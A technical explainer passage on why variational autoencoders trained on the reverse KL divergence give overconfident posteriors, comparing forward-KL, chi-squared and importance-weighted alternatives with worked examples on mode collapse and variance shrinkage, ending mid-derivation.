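# Overconfidence in variational autoencoders trained on the reverse KL divergence, and whether chi-squared, importance-weighted and forward-KL objectives correct it

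## How a variational autoencoder approximates a posterior, and what overconfidence means

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a machine-learning model that learns to generate data like its training examples and to infer the unobserved factors behind each example. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced it. Researchers have since used VAEs to make decisions as well as images, for instance to predict the effects of mutations or to find genes whose activity differs between cell types. Such decisions depend on the probability the model assigns to each possible explanation of the data. A VAE only approximates these probabilities, and standard training tends to make the approximation overconfident. *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Boyeau and colleagues, 2020) reports that the ordinary VAE became overconfident in a digit classifier and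 that its decisions suffered. Several research groups have proposed other training objectives to correct this.

### Hidden variables, decoder and encoder

An image x of a handwritten digit consists of hundreds of pixels, but most of the variation between such images comes from a few factors, such as the digit's shape, its slant and the thickness of the stroke. A VAE represents these factors by a short list of numbers z, called hidden or latent variables because they are not observed. Nobody tells the model what each number should mean.

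The model generates an image in two steps. It first draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which in Kingma and Welling's example is a bell curve centred on zero for each number in z. A neural network called the decoder then turns z into a probability for every pixel, which gives p(x|z). The joint probability p(x,z) = p(z) p(x|z) is quick to compute for any x and z.

Inference runs the other way. Given an image, which values of z could have produced it? Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

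    p(z|x) = p(x,z) / p(x),   where p(x) = ∫ p(x,z) dz

Computing p(x) is hard because it is a sum over every possible z. With twenty hidden numbers and a coarse grid of 100 values for each, the sum would take 10⁴⁰ runs of the decoder.

Kingma and Welling therefore added a second neural network, the encoder, which takes an image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each hidden number. These define a simpler distribution q(z|x), the approximate posterior. The same network is used for every image, whereas older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for each data point. However, the standard design restricts q to a single bell-shaped bump whose coordinates are independent of one another (a mean-field approximation), even when the true posterior has two bumps or strong correlations.

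### The evidence lower bound

Training needs a quantity that a computer can evaluate without knowing p(x). The derivation in Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, takes four lines. Write E_q for the average over values of z drawn from q(z|x):

    log p(x) = E_q[ log p(x) ]
             = E_q[ log p(x,z)/p(z|x) ]
             = E_q[ log p(x,z)/q(z|x) ] + E_q[ log q(z|x)/p(z|x) ]
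             = ELBO + KL(q||p)

The first line holds because p(x) does not depend on z, the second uses Bayes' rule, and the third multiplies and divides by q. The first term of the result is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), and equals it only when q is the exact posterior.

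When the decoder is fixed and only q changes, the left-hand side stays constant because it does not contain q. Any increase in the ELBO therefore reduces KL(q||p) by the same amount, so maximising the ELBO over q minimises that divergence, even though the divergence itself is intractable.

In an invented example, an untidy image has only two possible explanations, a 4 with a closed top and a 9 with a straight stem, and the model gives them joint probabilities with the image of 0.006 and 0.004. Then p(x) is 0.010, ln p(x) is −4.61, and the posterior is 60% for the 4 and 40% for the 9. An encoder that puts 99% on the 4 has an ELBO of −5.06 and a KL divergence from the posterior of 0.46, which sum to ln p(x) up to rounding.

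The ELBO has a second form that invites confusion:

    ELBO = E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) || p(z) )

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image from codes sampled from the encoder. The second is also a KL divergence, but it compares q with the known prior rather than the posterior. Software computes this form directly, so the "KL term" in a training log is usually the divergence from the prior and doesn't measure how well q approximates the posterior.

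### Two fits in one objective

Training adjusts both networks at once, and it is easy to run together what each of them is fitting. Summed over a data set, maximising the ELBO amounts to minimising

    KL( data || p(x) ) + average over the data of KL( q(z|x) || p(z|x) )

The first term concerns only the generative model, and is low when the prior and decoder together give high probability to the handwritten images. Minimising it alone would be maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model. The second term concerns the encoder, whose target is the posterior of the current model. This target changes with the model and is not in any data set.

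The first term averages over real data, so a model is penalized heavily if it gives almost no probability to an image that occurs. Kingma and Welling attribute the blurriness of VAE images to this, because when a perfect fit is impossible, the generative model ends up with more variance than the data. The second term averages over q, which typically produces the opposite error, an approximation with too little variance.

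The decoder's fit is only approximately maximum likelihood, because training the decoder raises the ELBO and not log p(x). The decoder can raise the ELBO by making the model's posterior easier to approximate with q, even if the model then describes the images less well. Lopez and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that the fitted parameters drift towards regions where the bound is tight. A small gap between q and the posterior is therefore weak evidence that the model is good.

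### Three divergences

The divergence in the ELBO is one of several ways to measure how far q lies from the posterior p. Three matter for VAEs:

    Reverse KL:    KL(q||p)  = E_q[ log(q/p) ]
    Forward KL:    KL(p||q)  = E_p[ log(p/q) ]
    Chi-squared:   χ²(p||q)  = E_q[ (p/q)² ] − 1

*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) uses "reverse" and "forward" this way, as does most of the VAE literature. Some papers swap the labels, so it is safest to check which distribution the average is taken over.

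All three equal zero when q and p are identical. They part company when q leaves something out. In the example of the untidy digit, where the posterior gives the 9 a probability of 0.4, the values are:

| Probability that q gives the 9 | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 15.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 2.09 | 159 |
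| 0 | 0.51 | infinite | infinite |

The reverse KL levels off at log(1/0.6), about 0.51, because it averages over q and so gives almost no weight to places where q is almost zero. The forward KL grows without limit, but slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability q assigns to those places. The chi-squared divergence grows faster, in inverse proportion to that probability.

If the encoder could represent every posterior and training always found the optimum, all three objectives would lead to q = p. In the two-explanation example, q can reach 60/40. When the posterior lies outside the family of distributions the encoder can output, the choice of divergence determines which compromise training reaches. For the reverse KL, Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026), in *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, describe the usual compromise as favoring a few high-density peaks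 and underestimating variances.

### Overconfidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and overconfident if they happen less often. For a continuous hidden variable, the model is calibrated if its 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, and it differs from accuracy. A classifier can pick the right digit for 97 images in 100 and still be overconfident if it gives every choice 99.9% probability.

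Overconfidence in a VAE can come from the approximation, as when the model's exact posterior is 60/40 but the encoder outputs 99/1. It can also come from the model itself. For example, a model trained only on neat handwriting might have an exact posterior of 99/1 for an untidy image that people disagree about. A better encoder fixes only the first problem. The two errors may even offset each other if q is too narrow and the model's exact posterior is too broad. Checking predictions against held-out labels measures the combined result, so it cannot by itself separate the two.

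Simulation can separate errors in the approximate posterior from errors in the model. If we repeatedly draw a hidden value from the prior, generate data from it with the model, and compute the exact posterior, the true value falls below the posterior's 80th percentile 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. An exact posterior is therefore calibrated on data from its own model, so any miscalibration on such data comes from the approximate inference. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) built a diagnostic on this fact. They recorded where the true values fall within the approximate posterior and tested whether the pattern is symmetric, since asymmetry indicates a misplaced centre. They judged a test of the full distribution too strict for most approximations, which can have a good centre and a poor spread. Passing the symmetry test does not guarantee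 good performance on real data that the model describes badly.

Imperfect optimisation also causes error, separately from the limits of the approximating family. Andersen and colleagues tested standard software on a one-dimensional problem where the approximating family contains the exact posterior. With the default settings of the package PyMC, the estimated standard deviation was off by about 5% for millions of iterations. Drawing more random samples per step, or switching to another common optimiser, removed the bias. An overconfident result is therefore not necessarily caused by the reverse KL.

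### Using the encoder after training

Most decisions require the posterior average of some function f(z). If f equals 1 when the digit is a 9 and 0 otherwise, that average is the probability of a 9. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw z₁, …, zₙ from q and take the plain average of f(zᵢ). This plug-in estimate treats q as though it were the posterior.

Self-normalised importance sampling uses the same draws but corrects for the mismatch. Each draw receives an importance weight:

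    wᵢ = p(x,zᵢ) / q(zᵢ|x)
    estimate = Σ wᵢ f(zᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

A draw gets a large weight if q produces it too rarely. The unknown p(x) would scale every weight by the same constant, so it cancels. Yao and colleagues point out that the plug-in estimate is the same formula with every weight set to 1. A third option is to discard q and sample from the posterior with a slower iterative method such as Markov chain Monte Carlo.

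The plug-in estimate has low variance, but its bias does not shrink as the number of draws grows. In the digit example it gives the 9 a probability of about 1% however long one samples. Importance sampling converges to the correct 40%. How quickly it gets there depends on q, and with 100 draws the behaviour is erratic:

- In 37% of runs no draw lands on the 9, and the estimate is 0.
- In another 37% exactly one draw does, and its weight, 66 times that of the others, brings the estimate to 40%.
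- In the remaining 26% two or more draws land there, and the estimate is 57% or higher.

Lopez and colleagues give error bounds with the same pattern. For a bounded f, the bound on the plug-in estimate's squared error contains a term that depends only on the distance between q and p and does not shrink with more draws. The bound for importance sampling falls in proportion to 1/n, but it is multiplied by the average of (p/q)² under q, which defines the chi-squared divergence. That average can be infinite, even when p and q are both normal distributions, if q is much too narrow. An overconfident q is therefore a poor basis for both methods, and importance sampling can correct for it only when the overconfidence is mild.

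### The Pareto k diagnostic

Importance sampling fails when a few huge weights dominate the sum, so one can check for failure by examining the weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard family of curves for the tails of distributions, to the largest weights (the top 300 out of 10,000, for example). The distribution's shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail is. The method, known as PSIS, also replaces those largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve, which makes the estimate more stable but adds a small bias.

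A positive k means that roughly the first 1/k moments of the weights are finite. When k is above 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite, and so is χ²(p||q). With smoothing, estimates stay usable for k somewhat above 0.5. As a rule of thumb, Vehtari and colleagues put the number of draws needed at 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at k = 0.7, and ten billion at k = 0.9. This is why the usual warning threshold is 0.7. Samples smaller than about 2,000 need a lower threshold, such as 0.5 for 100 draws.

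The estimated k describes the draws actually taken, which is often more informative than asymptotic theory. In one test the weights were bounded above, so importance sampling was sound in principle. But by 128 dimensions only a handful of the 10,000 draws carried appreciable weight, and k rose as the method broke down.

The diagnostic can fail, however, when q misses a region so thoroughly that no draw lands there, because no large weight then appears. In the 37% of runs above in which the 9 never came up, all 100 weights are equal, so the error can't be detected from them. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can be constructed, but report meeting none in their simulations and applications except with very small samples. A VAE whose encoder gives almost no probability to a whole class is close to such a case.

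Pareto k also compares q only with the posterior of the model that supplies the weights. Lopez and colleagues therefore warn against comparing k between models, because a model that describes the data badly can still have a low k if q matches its posterior well.

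## Mathematical results on lost modes and lost variance

An approximate posterior can be overconfident because it leaves out a whole peak of the true posterior, or because it covers the right region with too little spread. Both errors can be calculated exactly in small examples, and since 2023 several groups have proved that such errors must occur under certain conditions.

### A posterior with two peaks

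Suppose the posterior for a single hidden variable is an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred on −3 and 3:

    p = ½ N(−3, 1) + ½ N(3, 1)

N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The approximation q must be a single normal distribution, as in the standard VAE encoder. One candidate, N(3, 1), matches the right-hand peak of p and misses the other. Another, N(0, 10), has the same mean and variance as p and covers both peaks.

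| Approximation | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(3, 1), one peak | 0.69 | 8.3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| N(0, 10), wide | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The reverse KL is lower for the curve that misses half of the posterior, and the other two divergences are lower for the wide curve.

The 0.69 is log 2. Almost all draws from N(3, 1) land near 3, where q is twice as high as p because p gives that peak only half its probability. The left-hand peak adds nothing, since almost no draws from q land there. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on speeding up video generators, proves more generally that when peaks do not overlap, an exact copy of a peak with weight π has a reverse KL of −log π from the whole mixture. If one peak holds 99% of the probability, the penalty for dropping everything else is 0.01, wherever the other 1% lies.

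The wide curve does worse because it puts a quarter of its probability within 1 unit of zero, where p has only 2.3%. That region contributes about 0.64 to the reverse KL. The tails beyond ±5 add 0.43, and the regions in between, where q mostly lies below p, subtract 0.13. Narrowing the curve does not help enough, since the best normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, still has a reverse KL of 0.84.

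The forward KL averages log(p/q) over p, so the left-hand peak gets half the weight. Values there are about six standard deviations from the mean of N(3, 1), and log(p/q) averages 17.3. Half of that is 8.65, and the right-hand peak brings the total down to 8.3. Among normal distributions, the forward KL is always lowest for the one with the same mean and variance as the target, which here is N(0, 10).

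The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio p/q, so regions where q is tiny matter even if p is small there too. When q is N(3, 1), the largest contribution comes from around −9, six standard deviations to the left of p's left-hand peak. The normal distribution with the lowest chi-squared divergence is slightly wider than N(0, 10), with a variance of about 10.5.

Researchers call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mode-covering (a mode is a peak), and the loss of one or more peaks mode collapse. The wide curve also describes p poorly. Its most probable value is 0, which is very unlikely under p, so a decision that depended on the variable being near zero would go wrong if it relied on this curve.

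Collapse in this example also depends on the distance between the peaks. If the peaks are at ±2, the best normal distribution centred on zero has a reverse KL of about 0.23, against 0.63 for N(2, 1), so minimising the reverse KL favours covering both peaks. The two fits have about the same reverse KL when the peaks are near ±2.8.

### Two correlated variables

A posterior with a single peak can still lead to overconfidence if its variables are correlated and q treats them as independent. Take two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, that are jointly normal with variance 1 each and correlation 0.8. Let q be normal with independent variables of variance v. Then, up to a constant,

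    KL(q||p) = v/0.36 − log v

which is lowest at v = 0.36. This is 1 − 0.8², the variance that z₁ would still have if z₂ were known. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove the result for any number of jointly normal variables. The fitted variance of each variable is the reciprocal of its diagonal entry in the inverse covariance matrix, which equals its variance given all the others. So q reports the uncertainty about each variable as if somebody had already measured the rest.

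Under the forward KL, the best independent q copies the distribution of each variable taken alone, so v = 1. The chi-squared divergence is

    χ²(p||q) = v / ( 0.36 √((10/9 − 1/v)(10 − 1/v)) ) − 1

which is lowest at v ≈ 1.37. The next table gives the share of cases in which a nominal 95% interval from q contains the true value, if p is the exact posterior.

| Objective | Fitted variance | Coverage for z₁ | Coverage for z₁ + z₂ | Coverage for z₁ − z₂ |
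|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.36 | 76% | 62% | 99% |
| Forward KL | 1 | 95% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Chi-squared | 1.37 | 98% | 91% | over 99.9% |

An independent q fitted with the forward KL gives the right interval for each variable alone, but it is overconfident about the sum and underconfident about the difference. The positive correlation makes z₁ + z₂ more variable than it would be under independence, so the interval for the sum is too short. The same correlation makes z₁ − z₂ less variable, so the interval for the difference is much too wide.

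The formula for the chi-squared divergence holds only for v above 0.9. For smaller v, including the reverse-KL fit's value of 0.36, the divergence is infinite. The importance weights from this fit have infinite variance, with a Pareto k of 0.8. By the rule of thumb from Vehtari and colleagues, reweighting would need about 100,000 draws, even though the posterior has only two variables and one peak.

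The loss of variance grows with the number of correlated variables. Margossian and Saul show that if every pair has the same positive correlation c, the fitted variance approaches 1 − c times the true variance as the number of variables increases. For 100 variables with variance 1 and pairwise correlation 0.8, their formulas give a fitted variance of 0.20, so a nominal 95% interval covers about 62%. Yet the reverse KL is only about 2.5 in total, or 0.025 per variable, and the per-variable value tends to zero as variables are added. The ELBO can therefore be close to log p(x) even when intervals are less than half as wide as they should be.

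The proofs assume normal distributions. In tests on other posteriors from the Bayesian literature, Margossian and Saul found that the reverse KL reduced the variance on average, but not for every variable.

### The limits of an independent approximation

No objective could have fixed every error in the last table, because an independent q cannot match every measure of spread at once. Margossian and colleagues prove this as an impossibility theorem about three measures:

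- The marginal variance is the variance of each variable taken alone.
- The marginal precision is the diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix, which for a normal distribution is one divided by the variance given all the other variables.
- The generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix. It measures the overall volume of the distribution, and for normal distributions it fixes the entropy.

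If the variables of p are correlated and those of q are not, q can match at most one of p's variances, precisions and generalised variance. The theorem holds however q was chosen, and neither distribution has to be normal. In the example, v = 1 matches the variances, v = 0.36 matches the precisions, and v = 0.6 matches the generalised variance, which is 0.36.

The proof uses two facts about correlation. First, correlation flattens a distribution, so its volume is smaller than the product of its variances, and an independent q with the right variances has too large a volume. Second, knowing some correlated variables reduces the uncertainty about the others, so a variance calculated as if the rest were known is smaller than the marginal variance.

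A second theorem describes which compromise each divergence produces. It uses the Rényi family of divergences, which has an adjustable order α:

    R_α(p||q) = E_q[ (p/q)^α − 1 ] / ( α(α − 1) )

The α-divergence tends to the reverse KL as α approaches 0 and to the forward KL as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is half the chi-squared divergence. Margossian and colleagues prove that when p is a correlated normal distribution and q an independent one, no fitted variance falls as α rises from 0 to 1, and at least one increases. The reverse KL matches the precisions of p, and the forward KL matches its variances. Exactly one α between 0 and 1 matches the generalised variance. That value is ½ in the two-variable example, but it changes with the number of variables and their correlations, so no single α matches the generalised variance in general.

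The ordering extends beyond the KL divergences to score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of log q and log p. In the example, averaging over q gives a fitted variance of 0.22, lower than under the reverse KL, while averaging over p gives 1.64. With three or more variables, these divergences can give fitted variances of zero or infinity. *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference* (Chen, Nott and Tan, 2025) extends the result for averages over q to a wider class of slope-based divergences, including the Fisher divergence, which gives 0.28. Changing the divergence therefore does not by itself correct overconfidence, since several alternatives are more overconfident than the reverse KL.

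The ordering theorem does not cover the chi-squared divergence, which corresponds to α = 2. The proof depends on a weighted average of two inverse covariance matrices, with weights α and 1 − α. For α between 0 and 1, that average is always a valid inverse covariance matrix. At α = 2 one weight is negative, so the result may not be valid and the divergence may be infinite. For two variables of variance 1, the calculation above gives a fitted variance greater than 1 at every non-zero correlation, so in that case the trend continues past the forward KL.

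Margossian and colleagues also tested the ordering on six targets, five of them not normal. They fitted independent normal distributions with 10,000 draws per step, and obtained the forward-KL fit from long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The variances followed the predicted order for the normal target, a crescent-shaped distribution in two dimensions and a logistic regression with 25 variables. They did not follow it for two hierarchical models, with 10 and 91 variables, or for a model of financial volatility with 103. The entropies followed the predicted order for all six targets, but the researchers could not reliably calculate the true entropies, so this result does not show which fit was closest. They ran the intermediate Rényi orders only on low-dimensional targets, where the optimisation was stable, and did not test the chi-squared divergence. The ordering is therefore proven for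 normal posteriors, but may not hold for the variances of other posteriors.

### How independence can rule out a second peak

In the one-dimensional example, q missed a peak because it could have only one. A q with two or more independent variables can miss a peak even if each of its factors can take any shape, including one with two peaks. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove that this happens under certain conditions.

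Their condition is that the peaks lie apart along at least two coordinates. Suppose p has two equal peaks at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), each with variance 1 in both directions. Nearly all of its probability lies in the lower-left and upper-right quadrants. Now suppose q treats the coordinates as independent and makes each one negative or positive with equal probability. Then q puts 25% of its probability in each quadrant, so half falls in the upper-left and lower-right, where p has almost none, and this makes the reverse KL large.

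An independent q that puts a share c of its mass on the less favoured peak must put at least 2√c(1 − √c) in the two nearly empty quadrants. Even 1% on the less favoured peak therefore requires at least 18% in those quadrants.

If p has exactly zero probability in those quadrants, any q that covers both peaks has an infinite reverse KL, so the best q lies entirely on one peak. For peaks that overlap slightly, Sheng and colleagues write ε for the largest share of either peak that lies outside its own quadrant. If ε is small enough, the best independent q satisfies

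    smaller share ≤ ( 1 − t − √(1 − 2t) ) / 2,   where t = b / log(1/ε)

and b is log 2 plus the lowest reverse KL that any independent q can reach. In this example b is at most 2 log 2 and ε is 0.0027, so the less favoured peak gets at most 1.8% of q, although it has 50% of p. With the peaks at (−2, −2) and (2, 2) the limit is about 11%. At (−1, −1) and (1, 1) the peaks overlap too much for the theorem to apply. A version for more than two peaks limits the total share of all peaks but one.

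This collapse is a property of the optimum, so a better optimiser, more training or a different starting point would at most change which peak the approximation covers.

The weights of the peaks determine which one q fits, and q switches abruptly from one to the other as the weights change. For peaks that do not overlap, the reverse KL equals the divergence of q from the peak it fits minus the logarithm of that peak's weight. If the coordinates are independent within each peak, q fits the heavier one. Changing the posterior's split from 51/49 to 49/51 therefore moves q entirely from one side to the other, and a plug-in estimate of the probability of the second side would jump from 0 to 100%.

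The best q sometimes ignores the heavier peak. Suppose one peak has a correlation of 0.8 between its coordinates and the other has none. An independent q fits the correlated peak badly, with a reverse KL of 0.51 from that peak alone. By the formula from Sheng and colleagues, the best q then fits the correlated peak only if that peak has more than 62.5% of the probability. If it has 60%, the best q ignores it.

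Collapse need not occur when the peaks differ along only one coordinate. In one of their tests, the target had peaks at (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 0), with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The ordinary independent approximation recovered this target because its coordinates are independent and the first factor of q can have two peaks. A standard VAE encoder would not recover it, since each of its factors is a single Gaussian.

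Rotating the axes can turn the harder case into the easy one. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the peaks at (−3, −3) and (3, 3) both lie on one of the new axes, and the new coordinates are independent. Sheng and colleagues propose rotational variational inference, which learns the rotation together with q while still minimising the reverse KL. For two normal peaks with the same covariance matrix, the method's best solution is exact if the line between the peaks is one of the principal axes of that matrix.

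They tested it on two posteriors from models that split data into two groups. Swapping the names of the groups leaves such a model unchanged, so its posterior has two mirror-image peaks, each with 50% of the probability. One data set was simulated, and the other consisted of the durations of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. The ordinary independent approximation put no probability on the second peak in any of five runs. The rotated one found both peaks every time, but the smaller peak's share averaged only 27% on the simulated data and 30% on the geyser data. In another test, with distant peaks of different shapes, the rotated method also collapsed onto one peak. The researchers leave a remedy for more than two peaks to future work.

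The forward KL avoids the collapse but can add peaks that the target lacks. For a target with peaks at (−3, −3) and (3, 3), the q with independent coordinates that minimizes the forward KL matches the target's distribution in each coordinate. It therefore puts 25% of its probability in each quadrant, which covers both real peaks and adds false ones at (−3, 3) and (3, −3). Sheng and colleagues list the effect of the Rényi order on collapse as an open question.

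### Collapse during training

Even if a richer q can represent the exact posterior, training may fail to reach it. The following studies hold the target fixed, which is like training a VAE's encoder with its decoder frozen.

In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) analysed gradient descent on the reverse KL when both p and q are mixtures of normal distributions. They found collapse even when q could represent every peak of p, and traced it to two mechanisms. The centres of q's components can line up on the same peak, or the weight of one component can shrink towards zero. Whether collapse is likely depends on the distance between the peaks, and the critical distance varies with how unequal the peaks' weights are.

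A common heuristic against this is annealing, which *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes as a way for q to find the peaks gradually. Training starts with a flattened version of the target, proportional to p^β with β well below 1, and then raises β to 1. By analogy with physics, 1/β is called the temperature. The "KL annealing" common in VAE training instead changes the weight of the divergence from the prior.

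Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026) provide the theory in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*. Their target has two normal peaks in 512 dimensions, each 3 units from the centre, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and q has two normal components. In plain training, both components moved to the heavier peak. When the components started wide enough to cover both peaks, their variances soon shrank to 1 and both again ended on the same peak. Annealing from β = 1/90 separated the components.

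This happens because the entropy of q in the reverse KL pushes the components apart, while the other term pulls each component towards the peaks of p. At low temperature the push is negligible, and each component moves independently to one of the peaks. The boundary between starting points that lead to one peak and those that lead to the other lies slightly closer to the lighter peak. In 512 dimensions a random starting point is almost exactly midway between the peaks, so this small shift usually decides the outcome. With these weights, the low-temperature formula gives each component about a 96% chance of starting on the heavier peak's side of the boundary, and a 92% chance that both do. At high temperature the push dominates, so the components move to opposite sides before the pull takes over.

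Annealing works only if it is slow enough for its starting temperature. If training starts too cool, the components have too little time to separate. If training starts very hot but the total annealing time stays the same, the temperature falls too quickly through the useful range. Fogliani and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of collapse that agrees with their simulations, and recommend increasing the starting temperature and the annealing time together.

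Their main experiment fixed the weights of q's components at one half each, so it is not a clean case of training missing a better solution. For well-separated peaks with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, such a q has a reverse KL of 0.22 whether it covers both peaks or puts both components on the heavier one. However, the researchers report the same pattern when q can learn its weights, which makes an exact fit possible. They also repeated the experiment in 128 dimensions with a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms simple random draws into a complicated distribution. Without annealing, the flow always collapsed. The trade-off between temperature and time reappeared with both two and five peaks.

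Collapse can also occur when all peaks have equal weight. In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) studied a linear normalizing flow whose starting distribution had as many peaks as the target. The model could represent a rotation that carried each starting peak to its own target peak, but runs with different random starting weights ended with different numbers of peaks covered. In the failed runs, the model sent two starting peaks to the same place. Brandon and colleagues show that these collapsed solutions are stable fixed points of the training dynamics, so training returns to them after a small disturbance and a longer run does not help.

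They compared this with flow matching, which trains a similar model on examples drawn from the target instead of on the reverse KL. In their linear models, flow matching had no stable collapsed solutions, but the time it took to learn a peak was inversely proportional to the peak's weight, so a peak a tenth as heavy took ten times as long. In a non-linear network the delay was about fivefold. Stopping early therefore loses the rare peaks, but further training recovers them. A VAE encoder cannot use flow matching directly because there are no ready-made draws from the posterior to train on. The forward KL and chi-squared objectives have to work from draws of q instead.

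## Why a semi-supervised classifier can rule out plausible classes

In semi-supervised learning, only some of the training examples have labels. A VAE can learn from the rest by treating each missing label as another hidden variable, so classifying an image means approximating the posterior over its label. A label takes one of a few values, and a neural network can output any set of probabilities for them, so the label itself is not restricted to a single bell curve. Yet Lopez and colleagues, who found such a classifier overconfident on digits, argue that the reverse KL tends to give many classes zero probability because it can cover only one mode. The mathematics supports part of this argument but also suggests other causes.

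### The M1+M2 model

*Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma et al., 2014) proposed three models. M1 trains an ordinary VAE on all the images, then a separate classifier on the codes of the labelled ones. In M2, the decoder produces an image from a class label and a vector of other factors, such as slant and stroke width. M1+M2 applies M2 to the codes from M1 instead of to the pixels. With 100 labelled images from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, M1+M2 had an error rate of 3.3%, against about 12% for M1 or M2 alone. The paper reported error rates but not calibration.

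In the notation of Lopez and colleagues, M1+M2 draws a class c and a style vector u, uses both to draw a code z, and generates the image x from z:

    p(x,z,c,u) = p(c) p(u) p(z|c,u) p(x|z)

The encoder works in the opposite direction:

    q(z,c,u|x) = q(z|x) q(c|z) q(u|z,c)

The factor q(c|z) is the classifier. Averaging it over codes drawn from q(z|x) gives a plug-in estimate of the class probabilities for an image x.

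The image depends on c and u only through z, so the exact posterior factorises in the same way, into p(z|x) p(c|z) p(u|z,c), and the factorisation itself causes no error. Errors arise when a network cannot represent its factor or has not learned it. The usual encoder restricts z and u to independent Gaussians but does not restrict the class probabilities.

### Objectives for labelled and unlabelled images

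The objectives are easiest to write for M2, where u and c generate x directly. In the second stage of M1+M2, the code from M1 takes the place of x. If the label is known, only u is hidden, and the ELBO is

    B(x,c) = E_q(u|x,c)[ log p(x|c,u) + log p(c) + log p(u) − log q(u|x,c) ]  ≤  log p(x,c)

If the label is missing, the bound averages over the classifier's probabilities:

    B(x) = Σ_c q(c|x) B(x,c) + H( q(c|x) )  ≤  log p(x)

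Here H is the entropy, which is zero when the classifier is certain and largest when it gives every class the same probability. The first term favors putting probability on the class that explains the image best, and the entropy favors spreading it. Kingma and colleagues computed the sum over all classes, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. Lopez and colleagues instead used approximate random draws of the class.

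The classifier appears in B(x) but not in B(x,c), so the labelled images would not train it directly. Kingma and colleagues therefore added a classification loss equal to α times the average of −log q(c|x) over the labelled images, where c is the correct label. They set α to 0.1 × N, but their paper uses N both for the size of the data set and for the number of labels. With 100 labels among 50,000 images, each labelled image has a weight of 50 under the first reading and 0.1 under the second.

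### The penalty for ruling out a class

Lopez and colleagues support their argument with a proposition about M1+M2. Suppose the encoder is exact for z and u, and the model gives every class some probability at each z. As the classifier approaches certainty, the reverse KL from the encoder to the full posterior stays bounded, while the forward KL and the chi-squared divergence go to infinity.

With z and u exact, each divergence reduces to an average over z of a divergence between class probabilities. For the reverse KL,

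    KL(q||p) = E_p(z|x)[ KL( q(c|z) || p(c|z) ) ]

Suppose the exact class probabilities at some z are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Classifier's probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 9.4 |
| 0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.51 | 2.79 | 999 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.51 | infinite | infinite |

The proof contains two slips, although the conclusion survives both. It treats the reverse KL as a constant plus an entropy term, which is at most log C in size for C classes. Written out, the divergence is

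    KL( q(c|z) || p(c|z) ) = −H( q(c|z) ) − Σ_c q(c|z) log p(c|z)

The last term depends on which classes the classifier favours, so it would be constant only if the model gave every class the same probability. It equals 0.54 for the second row of the table, but 2.27 for a classifier that gives 98% to the third class. A classifier that is certain of the third class has a reverse KL of −log 0.1, or 2.30, which is more than log 3 (1.10). The correct bound at a given z is minus the logarithm of the smallest class probability, which is finite whenever every class is possible but can be large.

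The other error is in the assumption of exact inference, which as stated requires the posterior over z to be the same for every class. Because the class affects the image only through z, this would make z and the class independent, and the image would carry no information about the class. The argument needs only q(z|x) = p(z|x) and q(u|z,c) = p(u|z,c).

### Tolerance is not preference

A bounded penalty shows that the reverse KL allows a classifier to rule out plausible classes, but not that it favours such a classifier. Under the proposition's assumptions, an unrestricted classifier at the optimum would assign the three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and moving to these from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would raise the ELBO by 0.42.

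Tolerance still matters if something else has made the classifier overconfident. A classifier usually computes a score for each class, exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to the slope of the objective:

    slope of reverse KL for the score of class c = q(c|z) × [ log( q(c|z)/p(c|z) ) − KL(q||p) ]
    slope of forward KL for the score of class c = q(c|z) − p(c|z)

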